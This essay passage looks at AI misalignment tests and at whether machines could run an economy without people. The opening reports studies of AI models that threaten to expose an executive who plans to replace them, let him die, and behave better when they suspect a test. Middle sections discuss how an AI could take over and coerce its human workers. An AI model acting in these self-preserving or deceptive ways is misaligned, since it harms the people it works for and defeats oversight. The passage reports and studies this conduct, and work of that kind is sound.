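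The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, an AI system that handled a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and found information it could use to threaten him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

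In a more extreme scenario, the executive's life was in danger and the AI system could stop help from reaching him. Most of the models let him die in at least some trials. Telling models not to endanger people reduced harmful behaviour in these tests but didn't eliminate it.

### How much do these tests tell us?

The researchers built the scenario so that harmful action was almost the only way for the model to keep its job or pursue its goal. The 96% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI system in an ordinary office would threaten its manager. Most real managers, human or artificial, can delay a decision, ask someone or find a third option. The tests show what some models can do under unusual pressure, but they don't measure how often that pressure will arise.

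Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model made threats in 55.1% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This doesn't prove the belief caused the difference, but it is a reason to worry that a model could look safer in tests than it would be in real use.

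Newer results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never took harmful actions in scenarios like these. The improvement may be real, but the model also wrote more often than earlier ones that it seemed to be in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

The tests also make the harm unusually easy to see. *ManagerBench* tells the model that one option will hurt people, but the hospital's data contained no warning that a patient with a low predicted cost might be seriously ill. The software's developers wanted it to predict cost, and it did so accurately. A model could pass every question about sacrificing workers and still recommend that a hospital use software that predicts cost, because that target sounds harmless.

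Testers could hide signs of harm in ordinary records. For example, they might ask an agent to reduce a clinic's spending and give it files in which some patients cost very little because they had stopped coming. A careful agent would ask why they had stopped instead of just counting them as savings.

Researchers could also test whether an agent treats people differently when they are needed. They could give it the same choice between output and safety at two factories, one that would close without its workers and one that could replace them all with robots the next day. If the agent protected the workers only at the first factory, that would be direct evidence that its treatment of people depended on their usefulness. If it protected them equally at both, that would be some reassurance, although an agent that suspected a test might do the same.

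## When could machines keep an economy running without people?

A factory that replaced all its workers with robots would still need people elsewhere, such as at the power station and the company that repairs the robots. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has tried to define the point at which machines could keep running without any people.

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether it could keep copying itself if every human died. She applies the test to the AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain all of it.

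Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would need robots to run power stations, mend power lines and replace worn-out parts, including those of other robots. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but after that they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to cope with surprises such as an exhausted mine or a severe solar storm.

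Even if AI were capable of all this, it would also have to be in use. Suppose AI could run every power station, but people still ran them all. If everyone died, there might be too few robots in place to keep the grid going. Cotra doubts that the gap between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers could work faster and more cheaply by automating.

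### Why farms and hospitals are missing

Neither Cotra's list nor Critch's machine economy includes farms or hospitals, because machines need those only as long as they need human workers. Machines could therefore become self-sufficient even if robots still bruised strawberries or couldn't help a frightened patient into a bath. Fruit pickers and nurses might be as busy as ever, though only other people would need their work.

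Hospitals have kept hiring through decades of new technology, but that doesn't show that mines and power stations will keep needing people. It is still some evidence of the limits of robots' physical skills, because mending a pipe in a cramped basement, like caring for a patient, takes careful hands.

### How much protection does dependence give?

An AI system that killed everyone while it still needed people would soon lose its power supply. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need to do this: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without human support.

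The last condition matters because the first disaster would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI system would have to keep itself running while it looked for them.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system that had taken lasting control would not need to hurry and could keep people alive until robots were ready to replace them. On this view, the system's need for people would delay extinction but not prevent it.

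Cotra adds that AI might take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. It could trick or force some of them into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. A takeover also wouldn't have to kill everyone. She therefore warns against waiting for AI to become self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

AI systems' need for human workers doesn't protect most people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers would need others to feed and look after them, but even if that raised the total tenfold, an AI system could do without more than nine in ten people. And an AI system that underestimated its need for people, or didn't care whether it survived, wouldn't be restrained by that need.

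An AI population that had only just become self-sufficient could survive without people, but it would lose much of its output if they were gone. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages. At "adequacy", machines can just about do an industry's work alone, but output collapses if people leave. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output rises when people leave, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

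### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

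Lee has seen promising robots spread slowly before. Six years earlier, he visited a university where wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has since grown a good deal, but the robots still aren't widespread. Because they didn't need any major new technology, he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

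Cotra expects AI itself to improve very quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that she wrote in March 2026 that her January predictions had underestimated AI capabilities. This makes it more plausible that robots will soon have good enough software, but it doesn't show how long their motors will last.

### Are robots' bodies good enough?

Lee thinks today's robots have poor hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Dancing is easier for robots because "the floor doesn't do anything," as the head of a robotics company said in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*.

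Cotra thinks robots' brains are more likely to be the bigger problem. One way to check is to look at what people can do with bad hands. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two stiff fingers with no sense of touch. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. But companies used remote arms only where a person couldn't go, so the arms were probably worse than hands for most jobs.

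Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Durability looks like a harder problem than dexterity. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night. If its elbow failed after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000 in wages.

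Repairs matter even more if robots have to do them. Suppose a robot works for 40 hours before it breaks, and other robots need 10 hours in total to make the parts and repair it. A quarter of all robot work then goes into repairs. If each repair takes 40 hours, the robots have no time left for other work.

Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports a claim by the robot maker Figure AI that its humanoid worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory over eleven months and moved over 90,000 metal parts. That exceeds Binder's 1,000 hours, but hours worked don't show how much time people spent repairing the robot.

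IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* describes another robot that ran nonstop for 140 hours on an electronics production line, with a 99.9% success rate. If it handled one part a minute, it would fail about once every 17 hours. That is a minor nuisance if someone is nearby, but if nobody is there to clear a jam, the line could stay stopped. Lee compares the problem to driverless cars. A decade ago, Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long it would take to handle the rest.

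Independent reviews suggest that most robots still need human help. The technology publisher Techstrong finds that most commercially useful humanoid robots do limited tasks in controlled places, with people to set them up, supervise them or handle exceptions. The research organisation Epoch AI says that robots can't yet do harder tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial use, even when developers train them specifically for those tasks.

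### How many robots could factories build?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend to continue, because it began with very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

Sales of humanoid robots have kept growing. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100.

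The two sources disagree more about how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research says over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That would put only about 4,000 in factories and warehouses. TechNode says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. The categories may explain part of the difference, since a company that rents out robots for entertainment is also a commercial customer.

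| | Humanoid robots per year |
|---|---|
| Made in 2025 (Denain and Rivière) | 16,000 |
| Forecasts for 2026 (Counterpoint Research and TechNode) | 50,000 to 60,000 |
| "Clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand (Denain and Rivière) | 1.5 to 3 million |
| Plausible by then if suppliers expand aggressively (Denain and Rivière) | 5 to 10 million |

Without such a surge, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. For their higher figures, Denain and Rivière assume that demand takes off at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. Manufacturers would then need more factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They would also need more reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world's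 entire current output of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Making 100 million robots would take almost two centuries at 510,000 a year, ten years at 10 million a year, and less than four years if output started at 10 million a year and doubled annually. So once a good robot exists, production may grow faster than Lee expects. The more important question is when companies will have a robot worth making in such numbers.

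### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if such robots did all the work. He used US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculated the fastest possible growth if every industry's entire output went into more mines, factories, power stations and robots.

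*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the technical version of his analysis, gives a central growth rate of 0.788 a year with factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency. Roughly speaking, every $100 of equipment produces new equipment at a rate of $79 a year, after replacing what wears out, and the new equipment joins in at once. The doubling time is:

ln 2 ÷ 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years

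Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because a new factory is useless without workers. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. The doubling time stays well under two years even after allowing for the time it takes to build factories. Binder says his result agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar.

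Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy has too few robots and too few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

His calculation assumes AI that can do people's work, so it can't be used to predict when that AI will arrive. It includes the price of robots but not all the problems that worry Lee. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive slows growth only moderately, but robots that need a person to rescue them twice a day could stop the process altogether, however cheap they were.

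Chip production might also limit an automated economy's growth. One reader argued that even huge spending might not expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail. Another reader, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that rapid growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

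### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan have what economists call tacit knowledge, things they may never have written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge before anyone vanished, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that future AI might be good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

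Her first reply is strong for jobs that companies automate while the experts are still there to correct mistakes, but it doesn't help with jobs that companies leave to people. For those, AI systems would have to rediscover the missing knowledge before their existing chips wore out. If that took ten years and the chips lasted six, the systems would all stop running four years before they finished.

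### Would anyone pay to automate the last few jobs?

Companies have a commercial reason to automate chip production. Cotra says AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but doubts that replacing their workers would help much. He expects that chip makers have already automated most of the routine work, leaving people to do jobs such as fixing a machine that breaks down overnight.

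Investors are willing to fund humanoid robots before they make commercial sense, and State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, a review of a failed forecast, says they may keep doing so for years before anyone knows whether the robots work commercially. That gives engineers time to work on the problems Lee describes but doesn't guarantee they will solve them.

Lee thinks it is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and hire someone to bring it boxes. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job this way, then expand. This would make the economy much richer without making machines self-sufficient.

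Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks wouldn't hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. But companies could also earn enormous profits for years without automating those tasks, so the pursuit of profit might lead them to make machines mostly self-sufficient but leave them with less incentive to automate the rest.

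### Machines that aren't robots

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without millions of humanoid robots. Very intelligent AI systems could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. These machines wouldn't need jointed arms or dexterous hands, and might not need most of today's chip industry.

Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He compares it to flight. Engineers can build a plane faster than any bird, but they don't know how to build something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, nobody knows how to make a steel finger that heals after a cut.

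There is very little evidence for either view because no such machine exists. This means disappointing robot sales would count against only part of Cotra's forecast.

### AI in charge, with people as its hands

Cotra also considers an earlier stage, in which AI makes all the decisions but still needs people for some physical work. These people would wear cameras and earpieces and wouldn't need any expertise, because AI would tell them which cable to pull or which bolt to tighten. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

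Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to keep an economy running. Cotra imagines millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee is sure that thousands wouldn't be enough. He first suggests tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. He argues that people would have to climb telegraph poles and crawl under buildings all over the world, and that if a mine in Chile needed someone for 1% of the work, that person would have to be in Chile.

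If an AI economy had 20,000 mines, ports, power stations and factories, and each needed one person on hand at all times, it would need about 100,000 people, because covering one post day and night takes about five. This supports Lee's point that scattered jobs add up, but it is far fewer than tens of millions. An AI economy could also close every site that makes things only people want, such as coffee and shampoo, whereas Lee seems to have a whole modern civilisation in mind.

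The number of workers an AI system needs matters because they could refuse to work for it. A system that needed 50 million people would have to win over or control something like a large country, while one that needed 2,000 could bribe or threaten them individually, or look for people who wanted to help. Cotra thinks this is why the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters so much for judging the risk of a takeover.

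### What would show who is right?

Both of them name things to watch over the next few years.

| What happens | Whose forecast it favours |
|---|---|
| Humanoids become much cheaper, last longer and sell in large numbers, even with mediocre hands | Cotra's |
| Robots take over more of the work in chip factories and power stations each year | Cotra's |
| General-purpose robots stop getting better at unfamiliar tasks | Lee's |
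| Robots improve quickly, but companies buy specialised ones and hire people to help them | Lee's |

Cotra would still consider the last of these progress if the number of people needed kept falling. She most wants a map of everything that keeps AI running, with a count of the people at each stage, so that researchers could track the total from year to year.

Individual companies could contribute to that count. For example, a chip maker could try to keep everyone out of one factory for a month and record each time somebody had to go back in, and why.

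## Would markets still supply people whose work is not needed?

If machines could run an economy without workers, shops could still sell food to anyone with money. But most people get their money from work, so they could go hungry even if there was plenty of food for sale.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that something like this happened in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. He estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less food that year than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine.

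Sen explained the deaths in terms of people's entitlements, meaning the food and other goods they could legally obtain through work, ownership, trade or public provision. A landless farm labourer had to buy rice with his wages. Wartime spending gave other buyers more money, and the price of rice nearly tripled in eight months while farm wages rose much less. Even a labourer who kept his job could find that a day's pay no longer bought a day's food. Barbers suffered too, because hungry customers put off haircuts. In some districts the price of a haircut bought 70% to 80% less food than before.

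Employers and officials arranged cheap rice for many industrial workers in Calcutta, whom they needed for the war. Buying that rice helped push up the price in the countryside, where most of the victims lived.

Later researchers have disputed Sen's figures for the food supply. The historian Mark Tauger argued in 2003 that plant disease had destroyed much more of the rice crop than official records showed. Cormac Ó Gráda, an economic historian, also thinks there was a real shortage, but blames the wartime government for failing to make up the shortfall. If they are right, Bengal is a poor example of starvation amid plenty. But a bad harvest doesn't explain why landless labourers died in such numbers while landowners mostly survived.

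### If machines competed for land

A simple model shows how people could lose access to food in a growing economy. Suppose output is:

Y = A × N^0.6 × X^0.4

N is the amount of labour, counting both people and machines that can do a person's work. X is land and energy, which nobody can increase. A is the level of technology. With these exponents, 60% of output goes to labour, human and machine, and 40% to the owners of land and energy.

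Now suppose companies build 99 machines for every human worker, so that N rises 100-fold while A and X stay the same. The wage is what one extra worker adds to output, and it changes in proportion to N^−0.4:

100^−0.4 ≈ 0.16

The wage therefore falls by about 84%. Rent changes in proportion to N^0.6, so it rises about 16-fold.

| Who receives the income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 60 | 10 |
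| Owners of the machines | 0 | 941 |
| Owners of land and energy | 40 | 634 |
| Total | 100 | 1,585 |

For example, a worker who earns £30,000 a year where farmland rents for £200 a hectare could rent 150 hectares with a year's wages. After the change, the wage is about £4,750 and the rent about £3,170 a hectare, so a year's wages would rent only 1.5 hectares.

Better technology doesn't help with this, because increasing A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. If A rose 6.3-fold, the worker would earn £30,000 again, but renting a hectare would cost £20,000 a year. The worker could still rent only 1.5 hectares with that wage, a hundredth of what it could rent at the start.

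That may still be enough for this worker to feed a family, since the world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. But a labourer who earned £1,500 a year and faced the same rents would go from being able to rent 7.5 hectares to only 0.075, which isn't enough for even one person at today's average.

### What would change the result?

People would need less land if farmers grew more on each hectare. American farms produced about 4.3 times as much per hectare in 2023 as in 1948. Farmers would have to repeat that improvement more than three times to make up for a 100-fold fall in the land a wage can rent. Companies can also grow protein from bacteria in tanks, which takes much less land than crops but a lot of electricity, and machines would compete for that too.

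The model also assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell considers machines that can produce everything by themselves but produce more with people's help. For instance, a person who keeps a class of children interested might add more to a good AI tutor than to a bad one. One of his examples, slightly simplified, is:

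Y = (√M + √L)²

M is what machines could produce alone, and L is people's work. If L stays at 1 while M rises from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from 11 to 101, even though people's share of output falls from about 9% to 1%. So workers aren't necessarily getting poorer when labour's share shrinks.

The 40% share for land and energy is also much higher than natural resources' share of output today, which Trammell describes as fairly small. He thinks their scarcity holds wages back only weakly. If their share in the model were 5%, the same 100-fold increase in labour would lower the wage by about 21%, not 84%. A wage would still rent only a hundredth as much land as before, but land would account for less of the price of most goods. However, Trammell's claim about scarcity and wages covers only economies fairly close to today's, and one with 99 machines for every worker would be very different.

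Who owns the land and energy makes the biggest difference. In the table, wages and rent together rise from 100 to about 640. If everyone owned an equal share of the land and energy, people would be more than six times as rich without owning any machines, and they could keep as many fields as they liked for food. If a few people owned all of it, everyone else would live on the 10 units of wages.

### Wages too low to live on

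Matthew Barnett uses a similar model in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. A subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below this level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

Barnett worries that, in the short run, companies could add AI workers much faster than they could build the things those workers need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous job. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, and he thinks it plausible that this would keep wages up for many years.

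He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, more machines would mean less land and energy for each worker.

Hunger used to limit how far wages could fall. If they dropped below subsistence, workers died, and employers had to pay the survivors more. Employers who could use machines instead wouldn't have to raise pay, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine that did the same work, which might be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

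These forecasts cover only wages. Someone who earned too little from work to buy food could still live well on investments or public payments. Barnett's figures also allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. His probabilities are personal guesses that he doesn't derive from the model.

Trammell identifies another way wages could fall, even if land isn't scarce. A bakery owner can spend money on a better oven for a human baker or on a machine that bakes without one. If the machine becomes much more profitable, investors will stop buying ovens for bakers unless the ovens earn as much. Suppose tool owners receive a third of the proceeds when people and tools work together. In one of Trammell's models, making the fully automatic machines ten times as productive would cut wages by about 68%. Human bakers would have to become about three times as productive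 to keep their old wage.

Barnett replied that he and Trammell largely agreed about what would make wages fall, but that he thought those conditions fairly likely. Trammell's article doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Would people still have something to sell?

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two producers can both gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything.

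Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean ten rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. It makes sense for the person to clean, because each room they clean saves the machine six minutes, in which it can write ten reports.

But nobody will pay the person more to clean that room than the cost of six minutes of the machine's time. If the machine costs £500 an hour, the person can earn up to £50 an hour. If it costs £5 an hour, the person can earn at most 50p an hour. The person has a comparative advantage in cleaning either way, but can only earn a living from it if machines are expensive.

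In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests growing food, producing energy and delivering goods as examples. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary. Machines end up doing bottleneck work, with or without people alongside them, while people may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves. In either kind of job, a person can't earn more than the cost of doing the same work with computers.

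As computing grows, people's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Even at the higher figure, eight billion brains would provide less than 1% of the computing in an economy whose computers performed 10^30 operations a second. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54.

He nevertheless concludes that people's total wages would be no lower than before AI. If 1,000 typical workers could earn more by leaving the AI economy to set up a town without AI and produce what they used to, moving them would be profitable. Competition should therefore keep average wages at least as high as they would be in such a town.

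Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the town needs something scarce that the AI economy also uses. The 1,000 workers would need fields and fuel, and would have to pay as much for them as data centre operators would. He replies that AI would help increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, wages and rents combined would rise. The combined total also rises in the table above, which benefits people who own land.

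Some workers could earn less even if total wages rose. Restrepo expects the change to be gradual if its speed is limited by a shortage of computing power. If its speed depends on breakthroughs in software, a worker's pay could drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that worker's skills could do.

Two replies challenge his assumption that AI will be able to do everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on people to check AI's work, set its goals and take responsibility for mistakes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work will remain much harder to automate than thinking, and finds that people could then keep a lasting share of income however much computing grew.

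Physical work looks like the stronger reason for now, since robots still break down and need help. Checking is a weaker reason in the long run, because people struggle to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

### The horse comparison

Horses remained in demand through several waves of new machinery. Railways replaced long-distance coaches, but towns needed more horses to carry the extra passengers and goods to and from the stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors became able to do nearly everything a horse could. The number of horses in the United States fell by about 85% between 1910 and 1960.

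The price of hay roughly halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it, but keeping a horse still came to cost more than its work was worth. Bread could likewise become very cheap and still be unaffordable for people who earned almost nothing.

The comparison with horses fails in some important ways. People can own land and company shares, vote for subsidies and buy things for themselves. Horses could do none of this, and they couldn't learn to drive the tractors that replaced them. Farmers decided how many foals to breed and were the customers for whatever the horses produced.

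These differences protect some people much more than others. Someone with no savings has no property to live on, and can't be a customer for long without an income. That person would have to rely on votes, and therefore on governments being willing to help.

### Could people live on what they own?

Property income would let people buy food without working, but only if they owned enough property. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

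The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Houses don't make chips or robots, so Trammell and Patel doubt that their value would keep up. Land could become valuable if solar panels and factories began to fill it. It is now cheap enough that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

How much a person would need to own depends on what investments pay. If food costs $4,000 a year, a person needs $80,000 invested at 5%, but only $20,000 at 20%. An automated economy that grew very fast might pay high returns, which would help small savers but not people who started with nothing.

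Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening. So far, the growth of capital has tended to raise wages, because when there are more tools than workers to use them, tools become less valuable and workers more valuable. Robots would remove that correction because they can use the tools themselves. Wealthy people also save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary investors, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries could fall behind as well, because they have caught up mainly by giving their workers better equipment.

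People can fall far behind others in income without going hungry. If a family's income doubles while everyone else's rises 100-fold, the family can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if everyone is competing for a fixed amount of land, the family can afford only a fiftieth as much of it as before. Falling behind would make food harder to afford to the extent that producing it still depended on scarce land and energy.

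The AI researcher Beren Millidge raises a related problem in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. People who own today's shares and houses might fall far behind the owners of whatever AI makes valuable, as landowners fell behind industrialists during the Industrial Revolution. Factories and other new kinds of capital grew in value much faster than land, and industrialists who started with far less soon became richer than the old landowning class.

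This is a good reason to doubt that today's investors will stay powerful. It is less of a reason to worry about food, because most of those landowners didn't starve, and their land could still grow crops. A diversified fund might also buy some of the new companies, though it couldn't buy those that stayed private.

Even a large portfolio is useful only if somebody enforces the owner's rights. In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, several AI safety researchers doubt that much more intelligent machines would respect human property law. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, mocks faith in AI shares as a second stage of denial, after the belief that human work will always be valuable. Their objection is strongest if people lose control of AI. If AI systems remain obedient, property rights depend on the people and governments that control them. *By default capital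 will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that those people and governments would have less incentive to care about everyone else.

### Sharing what machines earn

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that if AI made output grow rapidly, governments could support displaced workers with a small part of it. In the earlier model, for example, output rises from 100 to 1,585 while wages fall by about 50, so a tax of just over 3% on the new output would replace all the lost wages.

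A fixed government payment would not replace the land that people's wages used to rent. Suppose the government starts by paying people a total of 4 units when all the land and energy rents for 40, so the payments could rent a tenth of it. After the machines arrive, the total rent is 634, and the same 4 units could rent less than 1%. If the government had promised people 4% of output instead, they would now receive about 63 units, still enough to rent a tenth. An allowance that kept up with the average price of goods could therefore leave people short of food if land and energy prices rose much faster than other prices.

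*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main ways to share the income. A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum. Trials have generally found that it makes people more secure and does little to reduce how much they work, but no country has adopted one permanently. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of the income from companies or other capital, so payments rise automatically as that capital grows. People must not be able to sell their shares, or those who needed money quickly would soon have no shares left.

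What a government taxes also matters. Growiec and colleagues think a "token tax" on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, because so few people own AI companies. But they expect software to become abundant, after which most income would go to the owners of scarce physical capital such as computers and robots. Revenue from the token tax could then shrink relative to the economy. They therefore favour basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

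Owners could avoid such taxes by moving their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel argue that preventing extreme inequality would take a steeply progressive worldwide tax. Such a tax would be hard to arrange, but a country could feed its people with a much smaller tax than it would need to make them equal. One suggestion for basic capital is to base each company's contribution on its sales in a country, so that moving its headquarters wouldn't be enough to avoid it.

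Control may matter as well as money. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that a national investment fund or basic capital gives people more control over capital than a basic income does. A fund that owned a large part of a food company could vote against closing its bakeries, while someone who only received a monthly payment could do little except shop elsewhere.

Trammell gives one reason to expect more redistribution after full automation. Governments now limit taxes partly because high taxes can discourage people from working, but robots don't work less when their owners pay more tax. Owners might still invest less, and they would have strong reason to oppose the tax.

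All of this assumes people still control the economy. Growiec and colleagues also describe a future in which AI systems own capital and run an economy alongside the human one. If the two economies competed for land, energy or minerals, the AI systems might stop respecting human property, and then no tax policy would help.

### How much land and power does AI use now?

Data centres are far from taking over the world's farmland. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and that this would reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Much of that electricity runs ordinary websites and business software rather than AI.

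An annual 415 terawatt-hours is an average of about 47 gigawatts. Even if data centres took up 1,000 hectares per gigawatt, they would cover about 47,000 hectares. Farms cover about 4.8 billion hectares, roughly 100,000 times as much.

Generating the electricity could take more space. If a hectare of solar panels produces half a gigawatt-hour a year, supplying all the world's data centres would take about 830,000 hectares. American farmers already use around 12 million hectares to grow corn for ethanol, which is mostly used as car fuel. Part of that corn comes back as animal feed, and the market isn't solely responsible for this use of land, because the law requires fuel companies to use ethanol. But it shows that farmland can be used to fuel machines without causing a famine, at least while there is plenty left.

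Competition for electricity is already more noticeable in some places. Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. They can raise electricity costs for homes and businesses on the same grid, especially when power stations and cables take years to build, but higher bills are much less serious than food shortages.

Covering all the world's cropland with solar panels would produce about 1,900 times as much electricity as data centres used in 2024. Data centres' demand would have to double about 11 times to reach that amount. At the International Energy Agency's forecast rate, roughly one doubling every five years, this would take more than half a century. If demand doubled every two years, as electricity generation might in Binder's fully automated economy after a slower start, it would take about 22 years.

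Companies would also have reasons to build in other places before they built on farmland. Deserts are sunnier than most wheat fields and far cheaper, and a nuclear power station takes up very little land. If investors expected machines to need farmland soon, they would be buying it now and pushing up the price, but American farmland still sells for a little over $4,000 an acre on average.

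## Would governments still provide for people they do not need?

Someone with no wages or property would depend on public payments and services. Whether governments would keep providing these depends partly on why they started.

At the beginning of the 20th century, governments in rich countries collected less than 10% of national income in tax. By 1980 they collected 30% to 50%. *Understanding the Social State* (Saez, 2022) reports that almost all of the increase paid for education, healthcare, pensions, and support for people who were disabled, unemployed or poor.

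### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues think states provided for their people largely because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships invested in education to help the economy and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

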